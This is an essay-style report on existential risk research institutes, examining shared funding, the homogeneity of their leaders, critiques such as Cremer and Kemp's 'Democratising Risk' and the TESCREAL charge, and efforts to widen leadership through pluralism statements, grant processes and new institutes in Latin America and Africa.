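Sharing a funder also exposes the institutes to the same shock. If Open Philanthropy lost interest in a subject, several of them could run short of money in the same year, however well each was managed and even if their heads had never met. A field with five unconnected donors of similar size would be safer, though each institute would probably spend more time writing grant applications.

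The ties do not show that the people involved agree. Cremer and Kemp criticised the field from inside it, as David Thorstad did at GPI, and Open Philanthropy funded the bibliometric study. These examples show that donors allow some criticism. They are weaker evidence that critics risk nothing, because people who kept quiet to protect a grant do not appear in the published record.

Being connected to an institute does not necessarily mean controlling it. Open Philanthropy could not persuade Oxford to loosen its rules for FHI. At CSER, FLI's money helped Cambridge bring in Connelly, who was from outside the network.

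Some overlap is also unavoidable in a field this small. Boards want people who understand the subject, and perhaps only a few hundred have worked on it for long. GovAI could have filled its board with people from outside the field, who would have been more independent but less able to judge its research. A mix would probably be best, with two or three outsiders who could ask why the same names keep appearing and other members who could judge the work.

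The public can mostly see only lists of successful grants, which are not enough to tell favouritism from quality. Data on rejected applications would be better evidence. Suppose a funder accepted 20 of 40 applications from people with links to its existing grantees and 6 of 60 from people without, giving success rates of 50% and 10%. That gap could still reflect better proposals from experienced applicants, so the funder would also need reviewers to score a sample from each group without knowing the applicants' names.

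## The argument that similar leaders distort the research

Critics of existential risk studies make three complaints about its leaders. They argue that a narrow group does worse research, has no right to decide what a good future for humanity would be, and holds its position partly because others could not get in. Evidence for one complaint is often irrelevant to the others.

### Three arguments

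The epistemic argument is about getting the answers right.

1. There is little data on human extinction, so researchers rely heavily on judgement when they decide what to study and how likely it is.
2. People with similar training, experience and outlook tend to make the same errors and to miss them in each other's work.
3. The field's leaders are similar, and they influence what everyone else studies.
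4. Therefore the field makes errors that more varied leaders would catch.

The legitimacy argument is about who may decide.

1. Nobody can say what it would mean to lose humanity's potential without a view of what a good future is.
2. Everyone has a stake in that future.
3. A small group should not settle such a matter for everyone unless it represents them or answers to them.
4. Existential risk researchers do neither, and governments increasingly listen to them.
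5. Therefore they should not settle it alone.

The fairness argument is about people who wanted to join.

1. Institutes offer jobs, money and influence.
2. It is wrong to deny people these for reasons unrelated to how well they would do the work.
3. Some institutes have done so, through their rules, networks or culture.
4. Therefore they have wronged those people, even if the research is no worse for it.

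An institute that recruited more women from the same Oxford philosophy course might become fairer but keep most of its blind spots. A citizens' assembly on the long-term future could make policy more legitimate without changing who runs the institutes.

### The "techno-utopian approach"

The best-known statement of the case is *Democratising Risk*, which combines the epistemic and legitimacy arguments. Cremer and Kemp posted it in December 2021, and an updated version appeared as Cremer and Kemp's chapter in a 2024 book. They argue that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" with three parts:

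- transhumanism, here the view that it would be valuable to explore ways of living beyond present human biology
- total utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much well-being as possible, partly by bringing more happy people into existence
- strong longtermism, the view that in some situations we ought to choose whatever we expect to be best for the long-run future

Someone who accepts all three will see a vast, technologically advanced future as enormously valuable, and its loss as the worst thing that could happen. Cremer and Kemp call this approach an "ideal type", a simplified model, and do not claim that everyone in the field accepts all three. They find much of the approach in the field's most widely read books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*.

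These values enter the research through the definition of existential risk. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By maturity he meant roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. The table compares that definition with human extinction alone.

| Possible future | Extinction of *Homo sapiens*? | Existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition? |
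|---|---|---|
| A nuclear war kills everyone | Yes | Yes |
| People live fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress | No | Yes |
| Civilisation collapses and never recovers | No | Yes |
| Posthumans gradually replace humans and flourish | Yes | No |

Cremer and Kemp think many people would be surprised to find the billion peaceful years in the same category as nuclear war. This is probably true, though they cite no survey on that comparison.

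Ord's definition is more open. He refers to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential without specifying what that potential is, and proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then decide together what it wants. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can identify threats to our potential before deciding what it is. They also think an open definition can hide values that Bostrom at least stated. Ord could answer that extinction is bad on almost any view, so people can work to prevent it while they disagree about the rest. Cremer and Kemp largely accept this about extinction and disagree with him mainly about harder cases, such as whether giving up a dangerous technology would protect humanity's potential or waste it.

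A moral assumption can affect a result far more than the experts' estimates do. Suppose experts agree that a programme would cut the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9%. If only the eight billion people alive now count, the programme saves an expected 8 million lives. If future people count equally as well, and there will be 10^16 of them, it saves an expected 10 trillion. Cremer and Kemp cite that number as a low estimate for a humanity that stays on Earth. Counting future people equally multiplies the result more than a million times, even though the experts' figures are unchanged. Cremer and Kemp think homogeneity does harm mainly because researchers who all make the same moral assumption may not notice that they have made it.

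Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the approach is unusual is mixed. In one survey they cite, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were male, but that survey is old and covers the association rather than the field. They also write that analytic moral philosophers dominate the field's highest levels. This is truer of the field's famous authors than of its current heads, few of whom are philosophers.

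They also argue that studying existential risk can increase it, because a threat of extinction can seem to justify almost anything. Their main example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future invention might by default destroy civilisation. He suggested that preventing this could require real-time worldwide surveillance, perhaps with everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones.

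A commenter on Cremer and Kemp's announcement of the paper called this an uncharitable reading, because Bostrom had presented the idea as a hypothesis, was unsure whether it was true and discussed how a despotic government could abuse such powers. Cremer replied that Bostrom had published the idea in a policy journal, in a box headed "Policy Implications", and had promoted it to the public. Cremer and Kemp did make Bostrom sound more certain than he was, but an official who read only the box could easily have missed his doubts.

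Other commenters complained that the paper covered too much and often made claims without arguing for them. One cited its discussion of differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. Cremer and Kemp had written that it was unclear why this would work better than a ban. An obvious answer is that a ban needs every capable country to comply, while a vaccine can help even if only one country develops it. Cremer replied that they had meant to list open questions, much like a research agenda, and could not address every counterargument. That excuses the paper's breadth, but they could still have given the standard answer and explained why it did not persuade them.

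### Pressure before publication

More than 20 people reviewed the paper, about half of them chosen because they were likely to be sceptical, and Cremer and Kemp posted the 28th version. They wrote that many reviewers had disagreed respectfully and improved the paper, but that others had accused them of bad intentions. Some had tried to prevent publication, largely for fear of offending funders. These were often senior scholars, who said privately that criticising effective altruism's central figures could cost people their funding from donors such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over the paper. They did not name the people who had tried to stop it, and wrote that they did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

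Several grantmakers replied in the comments. William MacAskill said he was excited to fund detailed criticism of effective altruism and longtermism, and invited applications. The head of EA Funds also offered to fund critiques. A third commenter wrote that anyone who had warned the authors about funders did not speak for Open Philanthropy.

These promises are some evidence that the senior scholars were wrong about the donors, although a funder that planned to punish critics would be unlikely to say so. But the fear could do harm even if it was groundless. The head of an institute that depends on grants has dozens of jobs to protect and little to gain from a controversial paper, and may therefore be far more cautious than the donor would want. Cremer later accepted that Open Philanthropy might be behaving well while researchers who depended on it acted as if it were not.

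Cremer named one critic of an earlier draft, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was acting director of CSER, Kemp's institute, when the paper came out. According to Cremer, he called the draft polemical and recommended focusing on one part, but also wanted a comparison with alternative approaches. Cremer did not accuse him of trying to block it. Ó hÉigeartaigh joined the discussion only to deny being one of the anonymous commenters, and added that the paper had probably improved greatly since the draft he saw.

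It later emerged that Émile Torres had co-authored an early draft. Some commenters thought this might explain part of the hostility, because Torres was by then publicly accusing longtermists of sympathy with white supremacy. Cremer answered that Torres had left the project before those conversations, that the paper had changed completely, and that none of the objections had concerned Torres.

Cremer returned to the episode in *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), which describes disagreeing with the movement's core assumptions as "rather exhausting". Nearly all the detailed testimony about the pressure comes from Cremer and Kemp. Without seeing the reviews, an outsider cannot tell how many of the complaints about rigour were honest academic criticism. Still, Cremer and Kemp's account is specific, and they published it under their own names at some risk to their careers. It is good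 evidence that some senior people discouraged criticism, but not that donors had asked them to.

### Do varied groups judge better?

The average of several people's estimates is usually better than a single estimate because some of their errors cancel out. Suppose n researchers each have a typical error of s, and the correlation between any two researchers' errors is r. The typical error of their average is:

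s × √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If ten researchers are each typically wrong by 20 percentage points and their errors are unrelated, their average is typically wrong by about 6 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is typically wrong by about 15 points. With a hundred researchers and the same correlation, it would still be wrong by about 14, so hiring ninety more people like the first ten would barely improve the average.

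Less accurate people can sometimes do better as a group if their errors are different, but variety can make up for only a limited loss of individual accuracy. If ten people are each typically wrong by 30 points and their errors have a correlation of only 0.1, their average is wrong by about 13. If they are each typically wrong by 40 points, their average is wrong by about 17, and the original ten are the better choice.

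Cremer and Kemp rely on a related result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who simulated groups searching for the best solution to a problem. Groups with varied search methods found better solutions than groups of the best individual searchers, who tended to use similar methods and get stuck in the same places. In the simulation, everyone could recognise a better solution once somebody found it. Existential risk researchers often can't, because they disagree about what a good outcome is and can't test their estimates by waiting to see whether an extinction happens. Hong and Page also varied only the searchers' methods, not their gender or nationality.

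Cremer and Kemp then cite the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who argues that inclusive democracies should on average make better choices than even a wise few. Her argument also depends on people making different mistakes. If most of the public underestimates the danger of a new virus, a larger assembly will underestimate it too.

Torres made a more specific argument in a 2016 HuffPost article that called the shortage of women in the field an "existential emergency". The argument relied on a 2010 study in *Science*, which found that some groups did consistently better than others across a range of tasks. A group's performance was not strongly linked to its members' average intelligence or to that of its cleverest member. Groups did better when their members were good at reading other people's emotions, when they shared speaking time more equally and when they included more women. The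 researchers thought groups with more women did better because women, on average, scored higher on reading emotions.

That explanation weakens Torres's conclusion. If reading emotions helps groups perform better, an institute could look for that skill in applicants of any gender. The study also linked better performance to a higher share of women, not to a balance between women and men, so taken literally it favours all-female groups over mixed ones. The groups also worked on tasks they could finish in the laboratory, while an institute may spend years on a question whose answer nobody can check. The finding about speaking time is easier to apply, since a director can stop a few people from dominating meetings without hiring anyone.

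Torres's evidence on the field itself was weak. A random sample of 40 members of a Facebook group about existential risk included three women. Jehn and colleagues later estimated that about a quarter of the field's authors were women. If the same had been true of the Facebook group, a sample of 40 would have included three or fewer women only about once in 200 tries. The group was probably much more male than the research field and so represented it poorly.

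A more convincing reason for variety is that people in different circumstances know different things. Wells-Jensen and Beard (2023) make this argument about disabled people in *We Have to Include Everyone*. Both write from experience, as Sheri Wells-Jensen is blind and SJ Beard is legally blind and neurodivergent. Wells-Jensen once watched school drama students improvise scenes in which they and a blind companion were caught in a house fire. The blind character was rescued in every scene, but in a real fire, with thick smoke and no lights, the blind person might well be the best guide.

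Wells-Jensen and Beard apply the same reasoning to global catastrophes. They cite rules of thumb that natural disasters injure about three people for each one they kill, and wars injure about nine. A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity might therefore injure between a third and all of the survivors. Planners would need to know how a society can rebuild when many of its people are disabled, and disabled people would be an obvious source of advice.

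Their argument about forecasting is less convincing. They suggest that disabled people may have more of the humility and adaptability that good forecasters need, but admit they know of no research on this. They also cite an informal survey of readers of a blog popular in the field, which found unusually high rates of autism, ADHD, depression and anxiety. If researchers resemble those readers, the field already includes many people with these conditions, though they may not feel able to discuss them at work.

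The best reply to the epistemic argument is that demographic variety does not always bring variety of opinion. Two people of different genders and nationalities with the same doctorate may agree about nearly everything. People with similar training can also disagree sharply, as the Global Priorities Institute's philosophers did about longtermism. An institute that wants fewer shared errors might gain more from a volcanologist or a critic of utilitarianism than from another philosopher of a different gender.

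Some critics mostly accept this. Cremer and Kemp ask for "cognitive diversity" and list profession and ideology alongside gender and ethnicity. The anonymous essay *Doing EA Better* draws on research on collective intelligence to argue that communities should be egalitarian and open to many sources of information, as well as diverse. Egalitarianism matters because a varied staff is of little use if its members are afraid to disagree with the director.

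### Who may define a good future?

One commenter on *Democratising Risk* objected that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose reports governments use, is unrepresentative too. Its contributors are highly educated and, the commenter argued, disproportionately white, male and Western. If a homogeneous group of experts should not advise powerful people on existential risk, it seems the IPCC should not advise them on the climate.

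The comparison with the IPCC shows that experts do not need to resemble the public to be useful. But the IPCC answers to its member governments, which nominate its authors and approve the summaries of its reports line by line. No existential risk institute has similar oversight. The Future of Life Institute answers to its five founders, and a university centre answers to a university that may take little interest in its conclusions. A better answer to the legitimacy argument is that the institutes only advise, and governments can ignore them. Charities and trade unions regularly press governments for policies without representing humanity.

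Cremer and Kemp reply that the researchers' influence is growing. The UN Secretary-General has included existential risks in a major report, and Boris Johnson referred to Ord's work as Britain's prime minister. Such influence is normal and often welcome, but it becomes a problem when a moral choice is presented to officials as a technical finding. Ord estimated a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, and Cremer and Kemp report that the media has repeatedly presented this as the chance of extinction. Ord's figure also includes futures in which humanity survives but loses its potential, so part of it depends on what he thinks that potential is.

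Dividing the work would solve some of this. Virologists can estimate how fast an engineered virus would spread better than the public can, but they have no special authority on how much freedom people should give up to stop it. Cremer and Kemp propose a similar division, separating the study of how humans might go extinct from the ethical questions of whether extinction would be bad and what kind of society is worth having. They would also put policy recommendations to assemblies of ordinary citizens, though Cremer has said that they do not want citizens to replace the experts.

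Citizens' assemblies leave people out too, as another commenter noticed. Future generations cannot attend, and they may have the most to lose. An assembly that represented everyone alive might still care too little about people born in 2200. The majority has also often been wrong about morality. Slavery was long accepted, for example, and someone who opposed it in 1700 was right to argue against majority opinion.

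These objections are good reasons not to let an assembly forbid research or control every grant, but weaker reasons not to consult the public at all. One commenter suggested, only as a thought experiment, that a citizens' assembly allocate Open Philanthropy's existential risk budget with advice from the funder's staff. Another expected such an assembly to cut spending on AI and engineered pandemics. A trial with a small part of the budget would test that prediction fairly cheaply.

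### The charge of eugenics

Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, argue that longtermism inherits ideas from eugenics, the movement to improve the human population by controlling who has children. They group longtermism with transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism and effective altruism under the acronym TESCREAL. Their paper, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, connects these movements to the pursuit of artificial general intelligence. They also discussed the acronym at a live event, which Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*

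Transhumanism does have a historical link to eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the term, was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But an idea's origins do not determine whether it is true or harmful now. Eugenicists also developed much of modern statistics, including the correlation coefficient, and nobody rejects these methods for that reason. Longtermism's link to eugenics is looser, because people can care about future generations without wanting to enhance them. Cremer and Kemp call themselves longtermists while rejecting much of the techno-utopian approach.

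Critics have better evidence in some longtermists' own writing. In his 2002 paper on existential risks, Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that less intellectually talented people would have more children and gradually make humanity less intelligent. He thought other developments would overtake this slow process, but it was a central worry of early eugenicists. Torres's case against Bostrom grew after Bostrom's 1996 email became public. In a Truthdig article that month, Torres argued that techno-utopian ideology draws partly on scientific racism.

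Critics also quote a 2013 dissertation by the philosopher Nick Beckstead. He wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries have more innovation and more productive workers. He was comparing the effects of saving lives, not people's genes, so this is not eugenics. But it shows how a theory that values lives partly by their effect on the far future can favour people who are already well off. His defenders stress the words "other things being equal". Saving a life usually costs far more in a rich country, so it could still be better in practice to give to the poor.

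In his apology for the 1996 email, Bostrom denied supporting eugenics as people commonly understand the term. Twentieth-century eugenicists had governments sterilise people by force, whereas most transhumanists want individuals to choose. That difference is important, but Wells-Jensen and Beard point out that disabilities would probably be among the first differences that enhancement removed, and that many disabled people want respect and accommodation instead. Even if each parent chose freely, the remaining disabled people could be left with less support.

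Others reject the grouping itself. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative about the people it covers. It is certainly a poor guide to the policies they support. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who for a time called himself a "TESCREAList" on Twitter, wants AI to advance as fast as possible, while MIRI, a centre of the rationalist movement, wants AI development halted.

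The charge is therefore a fair criticism of particular passages and a fair warning about enhancement, but it is much too broad as a description of everyone who works on existential risk.

### Fairness and politics

Torres set fairness aside in the HuffPost article to show that there were other reasons to want more women in the field. This may persuade readers who care only about results, but it makes women's place in the field depend on research about group performance. If a better study found that mixed groups did worse, the same reasoning would favour hiring fewer women, while the objection to unfair exclusion would still hold.

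The best reply to the fairness argument is that unequal numbers do not prove unfair treatment, since fewer women may apply. Unfairness in schools or universities may be why fewer apply, but an institute cannot correct all of it through its own appointments. The interviews and former insiders' accounts are more direct evidence that institutes and funders have kept some people out, though they do not show how many.

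Calls for diversity can also include a political programme. Wells-Jensen and Beard want to strengthen public schools and fight poverty, sexism and "all other systems of oppression". In their announcement, Cremer and Kemp called for breaking up big funding bodies and for more bottom-up control over grants. A conservative researcher might welcome CSER hiring more disabled people but reject most of these proposals, and could reasonably complain that a field that adopted them was becoming less politically diverse.

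The field already has political assumptions, however, such as a preference for developing technology carefully over banning it and a willingness to rely on billionaires. Institutes can judge each proposal separately instead of choosing between two sets of proposals. For instance, an institute can publish the criteria for a job without taking a view on wealth or capitalism.

### Has anyone traced a distorted finding to a leader?

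No published work appears to have shown that a finding was wrong because of who led an institute. The closest candidates concern choices of subject and policy.

Cremer and Kemp's main example is AI. They argue that Ord and others named AI as the largest risk, yet recommended research on making it safe when they could have recommended delaying or stopping it. Cremer and Kemp suspected that these researchers believed technological progress was inevitable, or wanted the advanced future it might bring. They were right that the field gave too little attention to stopping AI. But MIRI has since called for a halt, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for strict rules. Both have the same board members as before, so the change did not require new leaders. More varied leaders might have brought it about sooner, but nobody can check that.

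A related complaint is that researchers put speculative dangers ahead of better understood ones such as climate change. Cremer and Kemp think this happens because researchers look for a single hazard that could kill everyone, and overlook how a drought, a war and a failed harvest can make one another worse. This is a serious criticism of method. But the risk from AI looks much less speculative in 2026 than it did in 2021, and a narrow group of people took it seriously early, so similar people can share good judgments as well as blind spots.

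Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures as an existential risk, which a founder with different interests might never have done. This example comes closest to showing a link between one leader's outlook and the content of the research. However, he published the list three years before he had an institute to run, and he did not consider the risk important.

There is better evidence that leaders influence which questions an institute studies, such as Eva Vivalt's plans for more empirical research at the Global Priorities Institute. This supports the premise that leaders shape the research, but studying different questions does not make the research wrong.

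One direct test would be to have researchers with different backgrounds read the same evidence on, say, engineered pandemics and estimate the risk before talking to one another. If the estimates differed consistently by discipline, nationality or gender, a narrow group's average would depend on who was in it. Repeating the exercise with institute heads, this time asking them to choose what to study next, would show whether their backgrounds also affect the field's priorities.

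## Attempts to widen who leads

From 11 to 14 May 2023, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) held a joint workshop on pluralism in their field. At the time, Oxford had suspended Bostrom, who headed FHI, and Matthew Connelly had not yet arrived to head CSER. Eighteen attendees later signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (2023), which Gideon Futerman of Oxford coordinated and mainly wrote.

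### What the signatories promised

The signatories accepted that the field lacked the variety of methods, people and values it needed, and committed to changing that. They argued that evidence about existential risk is too sparse to decisively favor any one approach, so the field should pursue several. They also thought that disagreement produces new ideas, that reducing risk takes broad political coalitions, and that nobody can be sure which ethical theory is right.

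They named several neglected disciplines, including archaeology, anthropology and peace studies, and called for more opportunities outside the United States and Northern Europe. Their most radical proposal, on funding, was for the power to support different approaches to be "distributed among the community rather than allocated by a few actors and funders". They admitted that this would cause more conflict, slow agreement and require the most influential people to give up some power.

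But they set no targets, deadline or budget, and did not say who should give up what. Signatories also did not have to endorse every point. It is therefore almost impossible to tell whether they have kept their promise.

The signatories included Anders Sandberg of FHI, SJ Beard and Paul Ingram of CSER, David Thorstad of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) and Florian Jehn, who later led the count of the field's authors. Two signatories directed institutes of their own, Paul Edwards at the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative and Thomas Meier at a centre for apocalyptic studies at Heidelberg. None headed FHI, CSER, GPI, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) or the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and none signed on behalf of a major donor, so the people with the most power to share had made no commitment. Only people who had attended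 the workshop could sign, so the absence of a name does not mean that person refused.

### Objections on the forum

When Futerman posted the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter dismissed it as applause lines and asked for a list of what was underrepresented and deserved another look. Futerman conceded that the vagueness was a weakness, but said the statement had to be vague for people who disagreed to sign it.

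Futerman suggested, as examples, that researchers could borrow the ideas of vulnerability and exposure from natural disaster research, map how one crisis sets off another, or build a conservative political philosophy of existential risk on the work of Edmund Burke. Futerman also guessed that the field would have considered pausing AI much earlier if AI and geoengineering researchers had talked more. These suggestions were more useful than most of the statement because a funder could pay someone to try them.

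John Halstead, who has written about climate change and existential risk, objected that the signatories did not want all kinds of diversity. He argued that if differences were always a strength, the field should recruit more homophobes, more Trump supporters and more people who want China to invade Taiwan. He suspected that calls for pluralism were really attempts to turn effective altruism into another left-wing movement. Futerman denied this and pointed to the range of signatories. He agreed that the field would have to exclude some views, but said the community should negotiate the limits as it grew.

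Halstead was right that the signatories needed a criterion. They could have drawn one from their own argument from uncertainty and included people whose knowledge or methods might reveal something about catastrophes that others would miss. An archaeologist who studies collapsed societies would qualify, and so might a conservative who understands why voters distrust emergency powers. Homophobia alone would not qualify anyone. Another commenter had asked how the field could attract more conservatives. Futerman was open to conservative ideas but thought party politics in one country was too narrow a measure.

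Halstead also feared that institutes would start to choose staff by demographic group, and said he had seen explicit bias against the typical effective altruist on hiring panels. Futerman answered that mentoring, wider advertising and grants to more countries could broaden the field without lowering the standard for a job. This answers the objection for those measures, but Futerman's reply does not address how a panel should choose between candidates who are about equally qualified.

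A commenter who appeared to know CSER from the inside said that much of the centre was indifferent to or disagreed with the activist approach outsiders associate with it, but that the approach's supporters were louder and crowded out quieter kinds of dissent. Inviting more views would not fix this alone. Another commenter, who hoped to do longtermist work in Nigeria, wanted more basic support and pointed out that the $2,200 price of a coffee table could have paid for a bar exam.

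### Who decides about the money

Cremer and Kemp had already proposed breaking up the big funding bodies, giving researchers more control over grants, and consulting citizens' assemblies. They also wanted better protection for critics. Futerman added the idea of a lottery in which every proposal above a certain standard would have the same chance of a grant.

A funder could choose by lottery among the proposals that meet its standard. If 40 proposals met it, 12 of them from people with no links to the funder, and there was money for ten, those people would get three grants on average, even if the funder's advisers had never heard of them. But a lottery would not help anyone whom the same advisers had unfairly marked below the standard, and it would waste money if they could pick out the best ten. None of the institutes' main donors is known to have tried it.

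The process that advises Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded CSER and FLI, on grants comes closest to shared control. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, twelve "recommenders" estimated how much good each additional sum would do at each applicant. Tallinn decided how much to rely on each recommender and could adjust the final amounts. The fund's *S-Process Tracks* page describes two smaller panels, created in 2024 for work on what it calls fairness and freedom.

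| Source of the 2025 recommendations | People | Expected | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main panel | 6 | $6m–$12m | $14.97m |
| Fairness panel | 3 | $2m–$4m | $1.80m |
| Freedom panel | 3 | $2m–$4m | $13.99m |
| Average of all twelve | – | – | $3.58m |

The fairness panel had a quarter of the recommenders but accounted for only 5% of the money. The published totals do not show whether this was because its members saw less value in the applications or because Tallinn relied on those members less. Applicants who said their work served fairness received much more, about $14.3 million from all the panels together, though most of them had said it served freedom as well.

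Several recommenders were already well known in the field. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares of MIRI sat on the main panel with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who is on GovAI's board. From the figures, they do not appear to have favoured their own institutes. Of the $1.6 million recommended for MIRI, only $46,000 came from the main panel, which recommended nothing for GovAI. Even so, Tallinn was taking some of his advice from people whose organisations depended on his money.

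Tallinn has also tried to reduce that dependence. About $9.7 million of the 2025 money came as pledges that recipients could claim only by finding other donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund said one of its aims was to diversify funding. The fund again planned a main panel of six for 2026, according to its *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. So Tallinn has accepted part of the case for spreading decisions, but he still makes the final ones.

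The other proposals had mixed results. The break-up of Effective Ventures gave its projects more independence from one another but did not create any new donors. Grantmakers' offers to pay for criticism help critics who need money for a specific paper, but do less for a junior researcher who fears that a senior colleague will quietly advise against giving them another contract. An ordinary whistleblower policy would not help much either, because it protects people who report misconduct, whereas Cremer's colleagues were worried about publishing an opinion.

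No institute or main donor appears to have put its own budget or research priorities to a citizens' assembly. The donors seem mostly to have ignored the idea without giving reasons. The fairness panel recommended $195,000 for the AI & Democracy Foundation, which works on democratic ways of governing AI, but that money supports public consultation about the technology, not about how the field is run.

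### The Spanish-language observatory

The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) studies global catastrophic risks in Spanish-speaking countries. In March 2023, when it was called Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, it announced a new team, most of them Colombian or Mexican. Their professional backgrounds were very different from those of FHI's first recruits. The team included an anthropologist, a geologist, a food engineer and a lawyer with 11 years in the public sector.

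ORCG's two board members came from the existing network. Jaime Sevilla directed the AI research group Epoch and was a CSER affiliate, and Juan García was a research manager at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED). By late 2024 García was ORCG's director, according to its review of that year. ORCG raises money as a project of an American charity, the Players Philanthropy Fund, according to the donation page *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales*.

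ORCG began with three priorities: food supplies during a nuclear winter, epidemic detection, and AI regulation in Spain. It had three months of funding, which it spent on the food supply work. ALLFED specialised in this subject, but ORCG gave it a local purpose. Argentina and Uruguay might be able to feed themselves if soot from a nuclear war blocked the sun, so a plan made there could matter to the rest of the world. Within months, Argentina invited ORCG to contribute a section on such disasters to its 2024–2030 national risk plan.

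This early success did not attract the big donors. By mid-2023, Riesgos Catastróficos Globales had published two large reports and ten articles, but its main fundraising attempts had failed and donations from individuals were keeping it open. It needed $87,000 for the next six months, or $174,000 a year, which is about a third of what FLI paid Anthony Aguirre in 2024.

The donors ORCG did attract funded its work on AI. Longview Philanthropy supported its work on the European Union's AI Act. Open Philanthropy gave $212,510 over two years for a website on AI risks (*Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI Risk Explorer*) and another $110,000 for AI policy work (*Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI Policy Work*). In late 2024, ORCG warned in *Don't Let Other Global Catastrophic Risks Fall Behind* that most of its planned work on pandemics, food and general risk management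 would probably not happen in 2025 without new funding.

On 30 April 2025 ORCG made an emergency appeal for at least $55,000, which it needed within a month to decide whether to continue its non-AI work. The plans at risk included a campaign to prepare Brazil's food system for a nuclear winter and a biosecurity workshop in Mexico. ORCG does not seem to have said publicly whether it raised the money. In May 2026 Guillem Bas's EA Forum profile still listed Bas as ORCG's AI policy lead and showed no ORCG post after the appeal.

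ORCG could therefore propose its own research questions, but funding limited which ones it could pursue. Nobody forced it to study AI, which was on its first list, and Open Philanthropy has supported broader work in Spanish. For example, it reports giving $189,000 to Carreras con Impacto for mentoring and courses on catastrophic risks. But ORCG struggled to find a donor for the subject on which it had the clearest local advantage.

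### ILINA and the Cape Town fellowship

The ILINA Program, based in Nairobi, finds and trains African researchers. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, has law degrees from Strathmore University in Nairobi and from Harvard and is a doctoral student at Cambridge, according to LawAI's *Cecil Abungu* page. Abungu is also a CSER affiliate, and the research interests listed on CSER's *Cecil Abungu* page include traditional African thought about the long-term future.

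Tallinn is an important donor here too. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $369,000 for ILINA, about 1% of the round. ILINA did not depend on the fairness panel, which recommended $79,000 of this, while the main panel recommended $203,000. The money goes through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an American charity that had received more than $7 million from Tallinn by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* page.

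Unlike ORCG's grants from Open Philanthropy, this one was for general support, so ILINA could choose how to spend it. ILINA's programme has nevertheless moved towards AI. ILINA Program (2024) invited young Africans to work on animal welfare, pandemics and AI, and paid each fellow $3,500. The ILINA Program's *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, a later proposal seeking money to raise the stipend to $12,000, described research on AI and global catastrophic risk and did not mention animals. ILINA may have followed its researchers' interests, since Abungu works mainly on AI.

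Within AI, ILINA has some research questions of its own. The topics in the ILINA Program's *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* included how governments in the Global South could influence the development of AI, and how to make them more concerned about existential risk. Research on the first topic could change what the field thinks, while research on the second would help bring the field's existing conclusion to a new audience.

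In Cape Town, AI Safety South Africa ran a three-month fellowship for ten people with support from the Cooperative AI Foundation. Their mentors came from Google DeepMind, the University of Toronto, MIT and elsewhere, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close*. The organisers wanted to shape an African research agenda, and put the cost at about $20,500 a fellow in Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. Such programmes can produce future leaders fairly cheaply, but they don't provide permanent jobs, and a fellow who then moves to London doesn't increase the number of institutes in Africa.

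### Which new heads got secure posts

Leadership at the older institutes has changed, but unevenly. The table lists each institute's earliest and latest heads on record, with the date of the latest evidence.

| Institute | Earliest head | Latest head | Position of the latest head |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSER | Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | S. M. Amadae (June 2026) | One year at first; later terms unpublished |
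| GPI | Hilary Greaves | Adam Bales, acting (December 2024) | Institute closed in July 2025 |
| FLI | Max Tegmark | Anthony Aguirre (July 2026) | Founder with a vote on the board |
| MIRI | Michael Vassar | Malo Bourgon (May 2026) | No published end date; no vote on the board |
| GovAI | Allan Dafoe | Ben Garfinkel (November 2026) | No published end date; board without founders |

CSER and GPI brought in heads from other disciplines. MIRI and GovAI promoted people who had worked there for years, and FLI kept a founder as its head.

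Most of the heads who came from outside had weaker positions, and both Amadae and GPI's Eva Vivalt relied on permanent jobs elsewhere. Connelly was the exception because he had five years of funding. By contrast, Bourgon and Garfinkel took over nonprofits they already knew well, which could plan beyond a single academic year.

This probably has more to do with how the two kinds of institute work than with prejudice. Universities advertise their posts openly but often have only short-term money for them, while nonprofits can offer a lasting job and fill it without a competition. Nonprofits can also appoint outsiders, as the Centre for Future Generations did when it hired Thomas Lingard from Unilever. His terms are not public, so it is unclear whether he has the job security that CSER could not give Amadae.

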